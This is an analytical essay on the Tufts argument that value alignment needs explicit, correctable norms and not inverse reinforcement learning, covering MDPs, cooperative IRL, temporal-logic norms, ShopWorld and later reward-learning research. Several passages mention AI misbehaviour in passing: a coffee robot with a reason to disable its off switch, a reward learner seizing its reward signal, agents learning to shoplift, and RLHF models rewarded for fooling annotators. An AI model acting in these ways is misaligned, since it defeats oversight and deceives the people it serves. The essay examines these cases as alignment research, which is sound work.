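# The Tufts case for explicit norms over inverse reinforcement learning in value alignment

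## The proposal to learn human values from behaviour

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with what people value or want. One proposed solution is to have the system observe how people act, infer what they are trying to achieve, and then help them achieve it. The proposal uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence.

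Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, of the Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts University, thought the proposal inadequate. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), they argued that people can hold a machine to account only if it stores its legal and moral norms explicitly, in a form that it can reason with and people can correct. They did not object to machine learning as such, and they agreed with Russell that nobody could program all of morality by hand, but they disagreed with him about what the machine should learn.

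### Rewards, policies and the Markov property

Both camps start from the same mathematical picture of an agent, the Markov decision process (MDP). As Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, define it, an MDP has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. The agent's goal is to make the discounted sum of these numbers as large as possible:

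r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, call a policy stationary if it depends only on the current state; policies in general can depend on everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning means finding a good policy by trial and error, given the rewards.

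"Markov" means that the probability of the next state in an MDP depends only on the current state and action. The usual reward function R(s, a, s′) doesn't depend on earlier history either. It returns a number based only on the last state s, the action a and the new state s′.

Kasenberg (2017), in the blog post *AI Ethics*, uses rent to illustrate this problem. Whether you must pay your rent depends on whether you have already paid it this month. If a model's states record only the date and the tenant's bank balance, two tenants who each have $2,000 on the third of the month are in the same state, even if only one has paid this month's rent. The reward function then has to treat a payment by either of them alike. Adding "has paid this month" to the state would fix this example, but Kasenberg argues that a machine learning from tenants' behaviour could not know in advance which facts to add,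 and that adding the whole of history would make the problem intractable. How much this limits reward learning is one of the main points in dispute.

### Reinforcement learning run backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell defined the task in 2000 as using measurements of an actor's behaviour over time to "determine the reward function being optimized" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell gave the example of a domestic robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should learn from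 this that people value coffee in the morning.

Once the robot has a reward function, it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to pursue it. Kasenberg, who goes on to criticise this approach, gives two reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying the owner directly. The demonstrations may not cover every situation the robot will meet, and a robot on wheels may be unable to do what a person on legs did.

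Inferring values from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A function that returns zero everywhere fits every behaviour, because it scores all behaviour equally. Early algorithms chose the function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later ones assume that people are "noisily" expert, meaning that they are more likely to choose an action the higher its value, but they sometimes make mistakes. The algorithm can then assign a probability to each candidate reward function and revise it as it observes more behaviour. Both approaches assume that people more or less do what serves their values.

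### The case against writing the rules down

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explain why a system might need to learn human values from behaviour in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Designers can perhaps spell out what they want from a system with one narrow job. For a system that acts "autonomously and powerfully across many domains", they think this may not be practical, and they ask the reader to imagine a utility function (a scoring of outcomes) that covers an entire body of law. Translating the law literally into such a function is far beyond anyone's abilities. The result would also be unsatisfactory, because legislators write law for human interpreters, who apply it case by case using background values that a machine may lack. This second objection is the stronger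 one, since better encoding would not solve the problem.

An agent that learns from a reward signal may, if it is capable enough, take control of the signal instead of doing the work the signal was meant to measure. So Russell and colleagues look for systems that acquire values as they run, and write that IRL "may offer a viable approach". They suggest this tentatively, in one sentence of a long agenda, and mention alternatives in the next.

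Russell went further in an essay of his own, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), which set out three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them by observing the choices people make. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a human who reaches for the switch is probably about to prevent something that people would not want. A robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee would instead have a reason to disable the switch, since it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

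Russell meant machines to learn from books, films and the web as well as from watching people directly. These sources record how people act and how others respond, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". This matters for judging the Tufts criticism, which treats IRL as a behaviourist method, because awarding medals and jailing people are behaviour that also expresses moral judgement.

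He also conceded in the Scientific American essay that humans are "irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed" and have limited powers of computation, so their actions do not always reflect their values. He added that people's values conflict, and that some people are "just plain evil" and nobody should help or emulate them. Weakness of will is probably the most awkward of these problems for IRL, because it makes behaviour unreliable evidence of what people value. For example, a program that takes a smoker's tenth failed attempt to quit at face value will conclude that the smoker wants to smoke.

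Russell sounded more relaxed in the Quanta Magazine interview. He said there might be "some bits and pieces left in the corners" that the machine fails to understand or that people disagree about, but if it had the basics right, one should be able to show that it could not be very harmful. Arnold and colleagues report this as an allowance for minor "gaps", in quotation marks, though the word does not occur in the interview. Their paraphrase is fair enough to that remark, but it leaves out the larger concession Russell made the following year.

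### Ethics as a hidden fact

Abel and colleagues at Brown University made the most direct case against explicit rules, criticising work by Scheutz among others. In 2015, Scheutz and Gordon Briggs had described a robot that checks each instruction against a list of conditions, including that carrying it out would not violate a normative principle, and refuses if any condition fails. The Brown group called this a nice architecture for inference from rules, but objected that the robot cannot reason about conditions nobody has encoded, learn ethics, or act sensibly when uncertain about what is ethical.

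The Brown proposal instead uses a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the true state of the world. The agent receives observations, keeps a probability for each state the world might be in, and chooses the actions that do best on average. The proposal makes the correct ethical utility function part of that hidden state. The agent then has to learn what is right as it learns other facts about the world, and IRL is one way to do so.

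This arrangement solves a puzzle that Stuart Armstrong raised in 2015. Suppose an agent maximises a weighted mixture of candidate utility functions, and the weights shift as it learns. The agent can foresee that learning will change its goal, so its present goal may give it a reason to stay ignorant. In the POMDP, learning changes only the agent's estimate of a fixed goal, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding information.

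Armstrong's Cake or Death example shows the arithmetic. An agent gives even odds to two hypotheses: that baking people cakes is ethical, and that killing people is. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is right, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is right. It can also ask someone which is right before acting, without losing any value. Baking at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and killing at once 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking and then acting on the answer is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. Abel and colleagues rightly call this sensible, but the same figures imply that an agent with nobody to ask would kill.

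In the Brown group's second example, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route risks the robot and the long route risks the object, and the robot does not know which the person values more. It can ask, for a penalty of 0.5. The paper concludes that the robot should ask if there is a fire and otherwise take the short route. But its published values support asking in a fire only if the robot already thinks the object probably matters more to the person. At even odds and with no discounting, asking is worth 5.6 and taking the long route 5.7. The error does not undermine the framework, which is meant to weigh the penalty for asking against the usefulness of the answer. It does suggest that, even in a toy problem, it is hard to tell by inspection what a set of rewards will make an agent do. The Brown group list interpretability as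 an open problem, and knew of no algorithm that could put an agent's predictions and valuations into compact, understandable words.

### A human who teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, found two flaws in plain IRL. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of an owner who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the owner. This is easy to fix. The second is that IRL assumes a person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, whereas people who want to be understood explain, slow down and show where the spare coffee is.

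Cooperative IRL models the situation as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows a parameter θ that fixes the reward function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over θ. Each observes the other's actions, and both receive the human's reward. The human teaches and the robot learns when doing so increases that reward, although the rules don't require either.

The paper illustrates this with a small example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that the human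 prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's output. Plain IRL assumes that every demonstration is the expert's best move, so it cannot account for a demonstration chosen to teach. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, demonstrations designed to teach also beat expert demonstrations on every measure the researchers took.

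The model is a deliberate simplification. Its first author said on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019) that the model assumes fixed preferences and a fully observable world, and is "not an accurate model of the world". He presented it as a related problem on which researchers could make technical progress.

### Reward learning since 2016

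Learning rewards from people, as these papers proposed, is now ordinary engineering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this process as a form of IRL. They treat text generation as an MDP with a missing reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of one), and developers have to reconstruct the reward from human data.

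Cooperative IRL has grown too, under the name "assistance games". In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, call the RLHF pipeline the dominant paradigm and criticise it on grounds one would expect from the 2016 paper. Annotators can be fooled, which rewards deception, and nothing encourages the model to remain uncertain about what its user wants. They built an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player has in mind. Working alone, a simulated player needed about 200 building actions and completed 71 per cent of the house. With the assistant, the player needed 158 and the pair completed 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions. Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals, so this is a large advance in guessing what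 someone wants to build, but no one in the game is under an obligation.

### A notation for norms

The Tufts group wanted machines to store norms as sentences, and for norms that unfold over time they turned to linear temporal logic (LTL). It adds to ordinary logic ("and", "or", "not", "if … then") four operators about time, which Kasenberg and Scheutz define as follows:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
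| X p ("next") | p is true at the next time step |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q ("until") | p stays true until q holds |

Take the sentence "Whenever the rent falls due, you owe it until you pay it." In LTL this becomes

G (due → (owe U pay))

The formula means that at every step, if the rent falls due, "owe" stays true from that step until "pay" is true. On the standard reading of "until", it also requires that you pay at some point.

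A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores one step at a time. A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula is true or false of an entire sequence of states, so it can connect a payment on the first of the month with what a tenant must do on the third. Someone who disagrees with the norm can also find the part they object to and change it.

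## Why the Tufts authors say accountability needs explicit norms

Arnold and colleagues start from how people judge one another. Suppose someone turns the valve on a fire hydrant. Onlookers want to know what she intended, because her intention affects which consequences they hold her responsible for, such as effects on the houses, the children playing nearby or the water table. They also ask for her reasons. She may only have wanted water to come out, or to put out a fire and keep people safe.

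Onlookers compare what she did with local norms. Some norms work like taboos, which people only have to avoid breaking. Others are aspirations that people meet to different degrees. Kindness towards children, for example, ranges from helping up a child who has fallen to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. Norms can also conflict, as when she opens the hydrant to cool the neighbourhood's children in a heat wave while a drought order restricts water use. Praise and blame also depend on counterfactuals, meaning what else she could have done and what she would have done had there been no fire.

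A machine that works among people should be able to explain its actions in terms of intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals. A robot might, for example, learn to connect the words "standing in line" with a certain behaviour. If someone asks what it is doing, it could describe the behaviour it has learned to call standing in line, say that it wants a ticket, or explain how a line works. These answers serve different purposes, and a person who thinks the robot has jumped the queue needs the last one. Arnold and colleagues argue that tracking people's preferences does not equip a robot to give all three.

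Behaviour can also be misleading about which norms people follow. One person calls a nurse for a patient in pain, and another rushes over to hold the patient's hand. Both follow the norm of attending to someone in pain, and a robot that knew the norm could recognise this.

An inferred reward function is a utility that a programmer can edit, so the paper goes too far when it suggests that IRL offers no values or utilities that people can access and change. Kasenberg put the paper's point better in *AI Ethics*, where he described a reward function as a relationship between some numbers and other numbers. Anyone worried about the robot has to interpret those numbers, which gets harder as the robot's representation of the world grows more detailed. The numbers are also tied to one environment, so it is unclear how to transfer them to another whose states record different facts, even if the same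 moral principle applies in both.

### Learning from shoplifters

The paper's first practical objection uses a small simulated shop, ShopWorld. An agent has $50, and on the shelf is a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent. The agent can pick it up, put it down, buy it or leave. If it leaves without paying, there is some probability p that the shop catches it and it loses 100. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, the two options are worth:

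- buying: 60 − 30 = 30
- stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.30. This assumes that a thief who is caught keeps the trinket, which the paper leaves unclear. If the thief has to give it back, the expected reward for stealing is 60 − 160p and the threshold falls to about 0.19. Either way, an ordinary reinforcement learner in a shop with lax security will learn to steal.

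An IRL program that watches an agent steal repeatedly will learn to steal too, because a reward function that favours theft is the simplest explanation for the agent's behaviour. The program infers that reward function correctly, but from an agent it shouldn't imitate.

Arnold and colleagues admit that this is a problem for any attempt to learn morality by observation, and Kasenberg says the same in his post. A program that inferred explicit norms from the same shoplifters would presumably learn the norm of leaving without paying, so ShopWorld gives no reason to think that a norm learner would have learned better norms. It does support using norms that people can read, because a person could find the bad norm and delete it, or tell the robot that it is wrong. A learned reward function is opaque, which makes it hard to retrain the robot through conversation.

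### Places no demonstrator goes

The other practical objection concerns situations the learner never sees. A reinforcement learner should not have to find out by trial and error that stabbing people is wrong. An IRL learner avoids that experiment by learning from demonstrations, but it has no control over what the demonstrators show it. Well-behaved people stay out of forbidden situations, so it may never learn what to do in them. Arnold and colleagues say people have norms for exactly this reason, so that nobody has to experience something forbidden to know that it is forbidden.

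This is a good argument for telling machines the rules, but a weaker one for inferring explicit rules from behaviour. A stated rule such as "do not stab anyone" covers situations nobody has observed, whereas a learner that infers explicit rules still has to guess about them. If nobody ever walks down a certain aisle, it may be off limits or just empty. In the lab's later paper *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little's learner for a simulated supermarket treats every action it has not observed as forbidden, though they concede that some of these actions may only be inefficient.

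Arnold and colleagues' third technical objection is that some norms depend on the past in ways a reward function cannot express. They support it with a three-state counterexample.

### The hybrid architecture

Their alternative keeps reinforcement learning and puts explicit norms above it. In its simplest form a norm is written

C → (¬){O, P, F}{α, φ}

If condition C holds, an action α or a state of affairs φ is obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). The negation sign ¬, if present, means that it is not. F here means "forbidden", not "eventually" as in LTL. The shop's rule might be that if you are holding something you have not bought, leaving is forbidden. This one rule covers every state in which the condition is true. For duties that unfold over time, the right-hand side can contain an LTL formula, and an "always" goes in front of the whole norm.

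Because norms can conflict, the agent may not be able to satisfy all of them, so it maximises its reward only over the actions that satisfy them as fully as possible. The paper illustrates the idea with a 3×3 grid that has two goal squares. The one in the upper left is easier to reach and may carry the higher reward, but a norm forbids going there. An ordinary reinforcement learner goes there anyway, while the constrained agent learns the route to the upper right.

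The grid shows that norms differ in kind from penalties. It doesn't show that rewards are inadequate, because a designer could produce the same route by attaching a large enough penalty to the forbidden square. But a big enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty, as in ShopWorld, while a norm in the hybrid architecture rules out the option as long as some other course satisfies the norms better.

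Arnold and colleagues expect machines to learn norms from spoken instruction and observation. They point out that an explicit approach need not rely on hand-coded norms any more than reinforcement learning must rely on hand-coded rewards. The strength of their claim varies, however. They write in the introduction that architectures "must" represent principles explicitly, but in the conclusion they propose a "possible" hybrid approach, and the lab's web page for the paper calls a hybrid architecture "necessary". They identify things that IRL alone does not provide and a design that could provide them, but they do not rule out other designs, so their argument supports only the more modest wording in the conclusion.

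### A robot that explains its shopping

The lab later built a robot planner that could answer questions about its norms. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) returns to the shop example, this time with a pair of glasses and a watch for sale. The robot's owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. It has a rule to leave with as many things as possible and a higher-priority rule never to leave with anything unpaid for. The robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch, because no number of extra items can justify breaking the higher-priority rule, and the chance of being caught no longer matters.

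*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes how such a robot can answer a "why" question. The program first checks whether the question's premise is true. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. The program then checks whether the robot could have done what the question describes. If someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible. If an alternative was possible, the program makes it a top-priority requirement, plans again, and compares the norms the new plan breaks with those the robot broke. So when someone asks why it didn't leave with both items, the robot can say that it could have picked up both, paid for the watch and walked out, but that this would have broken a more important rule.

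That answer contains a norm, a counterfactual and a reason. A reward learner could replan in the same way and report that the alternative scored lower, but that would give the owner a score to dispute instead of a rule.

The 2019 team tested the robot's answers on 90 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had usable data from 89. Each participant read five dialogues and rated three statements on a five-point scale. One group saw the system's own answers, another saw vague hand-written ones ("The alternative would have broken more important rules"), and a third saw the system's content with the logical formulas turned into English almost word for word.

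| What participants rated | System's answers against vague ones | System's answers against literal logic |
|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is saying | Higher (p < .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| I understand how it makes decisions | Higher (p = .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| I trust it to obey norms | No significant difference (p = .060) | Higher (p = .004) |

The study concludes that the system beat both alternatives on trust, but its figures do not support this. The 2020 paper, which tested no new participants, reports the result correctly and adds that the study is not evidence for the explanation algorithm itself, because the versions differed mainly in their English.

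The study is weak evidence about accountability. No participant saw a reward learner try to explain itself, so the study cannot show whether explicit norms do better. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could predict what the robot would do next or spot a bad rule. The algorithm also needs a world without chance events and a robot that knows exactly how that world works, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, among other factors.

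A companion system lets people change the norms by talking. In the examples in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the user says "You must not leave the store", and the robot adds the rule and then lists its earlier departure as a violation. The user can also ask the robot to suppose that a rule did not exist, hear what it would have done, and say "make it so" to adopt the change. This is the repair promised in the 2017 paper, and it requires no retraining.

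However, the language system handles only simple norms, those with a single "always" or "eventually" applied to a list of facts. It could not discuss a norm such as owing rent until you pay it, although the lab had turned to temporal logic to express norms of that kind. The user also has to state a norm exactly to remove it. Because new norms outrank old ones, a stranger could talk the robot into stealing. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and perhaps making some moral norms permanent, but logic can't settle who should be allowed to correct the robot, which is itself a question of accountability.

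### Correction without explanation

A defender of reward learning can reply that correction matters more than explanation. Russell's uncertain machine lets people switch it off, and a cooperative IRL robot treats all its owner's actions as evidence of what the owner wants. This may be enough accountability for a robot that fetches coffee. If it brings the wrong cup, the owner complains and the robot revises its estimate.

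Some reward functions are easy to read. ShopWorld's is a short list that anyone can follow, and in the office-supplies example a single number specified what the human wanted. A thousand interacting temporal formulas would be harder to inspect than either. The Tufts authors tend to compare small sets of norms with large learned reward functions, which makes the difference in readability look larger than it is.

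Scheutz and Little reply that correction leaves some people without an answer. The shopkeeper is not the robot's owner and may want to know why it walked out with the watch. The robot also has to guess how broadly a correction applies, since an owner who stops it at the door may object to taking this watch or to theft in general. Scheutz and Little hold that reinforcement learners never form normative principles and so cannot reason with them, trade them off or cite them in their defence. They conclude that IRL and cooperative IRL are unsuitable wherever people expect explanations. Their experiments measured how fast agents learned and how many norms they broke, so this conclusion rests on argument rather than experimental results.

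The reply seems right for robots that deal with strangers, but it does not follow that a robot must use the norms to make every choice. A reward learner that kept a separate, accurate record of its reasons would also satisfy the shopkeeper, though nobody in this dispute has shown how to build one.

### When a written norm governs behaviour

The Tufts planner computes the robot's actions from its norms, so if someone deletes the rule against theft, the robot will take both items. The rule still depends on the robot recognising when something is "bought" or "held". A robot that mistook a price tag for a receipt could steal while following a readable rule. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, accept that real robots will have to derive such facts from raw sensor data, and that using deep learning for this may make the system harder to interpret.

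Language models trained on written principles are a harder case. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish plain-English documents about how their models should behave, and use them in training. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) includes "principle-driven AI systems" among its examples of combining top-down moral principles with reinforcement learning. Such a model is not a hybrid in the Tufts sense. Training on the document adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and afterwards no one can point to the part of the model that holds a given sentence. If the developer edits the document, the model doesn't change until it is retrained. A developer can also include the text in the model's input each time it runs, so that edits take effect at once, but the weights still determine how the model uses the text.

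Such a model can quote its principles when a user asks for a reason, probably more fluently than the shopping robot can. But the design does not guarantee that the quoted principle produced the behaviour. A public document does give people a standard to which they can hold the developer. That is useful, though Arnold and colleagues wanted a machine that reasons from the norm itself.

Two members of the lab have since questioned whether the wording of a norm is enough. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that no proposal so far, including the logic-based ones, had tried to capture it. They want to combine common-sense inference with learning from data. Their position is close to Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's objection to coding the law, which legislators write for readers with background values.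 Their earlier paper *Extended Norms* (2022) suggested that neither learned preferences nor explicit norms might be sufficient when robots work with people in real settings.

### Rules for the law, data for manners

In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) cite the 2017 paper and combine the two approaches. Written rules cover safety and law, while a model trained on examples of behaviour covers unwritten social norms, which they consider too numerous and changeable to write down. If the agent picks an action that the rules forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted one. Departing from the social norms lowers the agent's "reputation", a number between 0 and 1 that scales down its rewards and recovers gradually as it behaves well.

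They tested this on a simulated car crossing a busy junction, where the task reward favoured speed. The simulated human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps. With written rules alone, the car took about 150, staying within the law but accelerating aggressively. With learned norms alone, it took about 160 and drove through the junction without giving way. With both, it averaged 225, and its driving was statistically indistinguishable from that of the simulated humans.

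The result favours a hybrid, but the researchers gave it an advantage by switching off the simulator's safety checks for the car that had only learned norms. The hybrid's social half also lets the agent trade good behaviour against reward, as in ShopWorld. In a grid where the polite route goes round a lawn, some route across the grass earns more reward until the agent needs nine steps of good behaviour to restore its reputation. Varys and colleagues also do not consider the learned half communicable, because it may be a neural network, so their car could cite the speed limit but could not explain its polite behaviour.

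### Where the norms come from

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, largely agree with the Tufts group and say they are indebted to its criticism of IRL. They worry that a machine that learns norms by observing people derives an "ought" from an "is", because the way people behave doesn't show how they ought to behave. Observing better people doesn't solve this, since research finds that even professional ethicists' moral judgements are open to bias, and someone still needs a standard for deciding who the better people are.

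The Tufts authors therefore give observation a smaller role. In their approach, designers take principles from moral philosophy, such as respect for autonomy, and state them in formal logic. For each planned action, the principles yield a test proposition, a factual claim that must be true for the action to be ethical. The machine can use learning to find out whether it is true. People's preferences can count among the facts but can never be the source of a principle.

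Kim and colleagues describe the Tufts design as placing rules on what a machine learns through IRL. This is slightly inaccurate, because the norms constrain an ordinary reinforcement learner and may themselves be learned from observation. The correction strengthens their objection, since if a robot learns its norms from shoplifters, storing them as logic makes them legible but doesn't make them right. The Tufts group can answer that accountability requires only that people be able to find and challenge a norm. That is reasonable, but it makes the quality of the machine's ethics depend on the people who check them.

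Those people also change their minds. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, studies how groups decide what is acceptable. *Community Perspective*, a profile of her by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, contrasts her findings with the usual practice of embedding values in AI as a fixed ground truth. On her account, human norms come from continuing interaction within groups. A list of norms that nobody updates therefore has the same problem as a reward function learned once. Olson and Salas-Damian (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, have begun to build planners whose norms change over time. An explicit norm is easier to revise than a learned reward, but someone still has to notice that it is out of date.

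## Whether a reward function can express norms that depend on the past

Arnold and colleagues illustrate their third technical objection with an environment that has only three states, s0, s1 and s2. From s0 or s2 the agent can only move to s1. At s1 it has a choice between action a1, which leads to s2, and action a2, which leads to s0. Two norms govern the choice: coming from s0 the agent must go on to s2, and coming from s2 it must go to s0. In LTL these become

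G (at s0 → X X at s2)

G (at s2 → X X at s0)

An agent that obeys both norms visits s0, s1, s2, s1, s0, s1, s2 and so on, alternating between a1 and a2 each time it reaches s1.

No stationary policy can do this, because s1 is the same state whichever way the agent came. Suppose the policy chooses a1 with probability x on every visit to s1. An agent that chose a1 last time went to s2, so it has now come from s2 and must choose a2. In general it breaks a norm whenever it makes the same choice twice running. Two a1s in a row have probability x² and two a2s have probability (1 − x)², so in the long run the share of visits on which it breaks a norm is

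x² + (1 − x)²

This is lowest at x = ½, where it equals ½, so the best a stationary policy can do is toss a coin. A policy that always makes the same choice may be right on the first visit but is wrong on every later one.

The paper's failure rate of 50 per cent for every stationary policy, including fixed choices, holds only on the demonstrator's own histories. The demonstrator reaches s1 equally often from each side, so any stationary policy would disagree with it half the time. But an agent that follows the policy makes its own history. With x at 0.9, it breaks a norm on 82 per cent of visits, so the paper's figure understates its case.

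Markovian rewards also cannot single out a policy that alternates between a trip from s1 to s2 and back and a trip from s1 to s0 and back. Each trip earns a discounted total. If one trip earns more, repeating it beats alternating. If they earn the same, every policy earns the same, including one that breaks a norm on every visit. Any Markovian reward function that makes alternating optimal therefore makes every policy optimal, and an IRL program that found such a function would have learned nothing about the norms.

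The remedy is to split s1 into two states, "s1 from s0" and "s1 from s2". The reward function can then give a reward of 1 for taking a1 at "s1 from s0" or a2 at "s1 from s2", and 0 otherwise. The best policy under this function is stationary and obeys both norms. The example therefore rules out Markovian rewards over the original three states, but not rewards in general. Arnold and colleagues accept this and call the remedy "moral splitting". They also mention "moral grouping", which would start from full histories and merge those that are morally alike. They object that IRL does neither, so some other process has to do it.

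### A care robot that needs consent

In their 2018 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues tested for the same failure in a more realistic setting. A robot should give care to an ailing person if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. At each step the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records only the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the last step, so there are six states. In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps, and a standard IRL program inferred a reward function from the demonstrations. The resulting policy took the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps in every trial.

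Kasenberg and colleagues blame the Markov property. The right action depends on the last signal, they argue, and the state does not contain that signal except at the moment the person gives it. This diagnosis is wrong, as a reader can check by hand. A robot that has obeyed the norm so far gave care at the last step only if the person wanted it, so its own last action tells it what the last signal was. The following policy depends only on the current state:

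| Signal now | Gave care at the last step? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Either | Give care |
| Withdrawal | Either | Withhold care |
| None | Yes | Give care |
| None | No | Withhold care |

It satisfies the norm from the first signal onwards, and before that the norm requires nothing.

IRL failed because of the rewards it could choose from. The experimenters gave it one feature per state, so the reward could depend on the state but not on the action. In this environment the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance. If V is the value of the next state, the advantage of giving care over withholding it is

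γ × (expected V after giving care − expected V after withholding it)

The current state doesn't appear in this expression, so a reward that depends only on the state favours the same action in all six. A robot that always or never gives care will be wrong about half the time, which fits the reported range.

In the simulation, a reward on state-action pairs would have been enough. It could assign 1 to each action in the table and 0 to the alternative. This reward is Markovian, and the paper's definition of a reward function, R(s, a, s′), allows it. The simulation therefore shows only a limit of the chosen features. The argument that Markovian rewards are limited depends on the three-state example, where the current state contains no information about where the agent came from.

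The policy in the table has a weakness because it uses the robot's behaviour as its memory. If a fault made the robot give care once against the person's wishes, it would keep giving care until the next signal. Such a fault cannot occur in the simulation, but a real care robot should keep a separate record of the person's last signal.

### "Add it to the state"

As with the rent example, defenders of IRL can reply that the designer should add the missing fact to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that this reply requires one of three assumptions, and they either reject each assumption or use it against IRL's defenders.

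One assumption is that designers will foresee every morally relevant fact about the past. Kasenberg and colleagues think this is almost certainly false for a robot in general social settings, and they argue that such foresight would be "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm", making IRL unnecessary. Their doubt about foresight is plausible, but calling it equivalent to knowing the norm goes too far. A designer can make the robot remember the last consent signal without telling it whether to obey the signal, do the opposite, or ignore it, so the robot still has to learn that from behaviour.

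Alternatively, designers could store the agent's entire history, but then the agent would never be in the same state twice. Storing only recent history could still require many states and miss the relevant signal. In the consent simulation, one bit is enough to record the last signal, whereas a robot that remembered the last ten steps would have to distinguish 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of signals. About 11 per cent of the time, none of those ten steps would contain a signal.

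That defeats a program that keeps a separate entry for each state, but language models already learn from whole histories. With RLHF, a reward can depend on whether the user withdrew a permission twenty messages ago. Long texts rarely repeat, but a neural network can learn which differences between them matter. Kasenberg and colleagues similarly suggested that the hidden states of a recurrent neural network could store the relevant history. They doubted that this approach would suit ethics, because people could not interpret it. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns accountability, not what rewards can express.

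The last option is for the agent to work out for itself what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that norm inference does this, because it translates each candidate formula into an automaton, a small machine that stores only as much history as the formula needs. They concede that other methods could in principle learn a memory and a reward function together. Most later research has taken that approach.

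### What later theorems established

David Abel and Michael Littman, who co-wrote the Brown proposal that the Tufts group had criticised, later helped to prove that Markovian rewards cannot express every task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, the paper shows that there are environments and tasks for which no Markovian reward works.

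One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markovian reward makes those four better than all the rest. In a smaller example with two states and two actions, the agent must choose a different action in each state. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal, much as in the three-state example.

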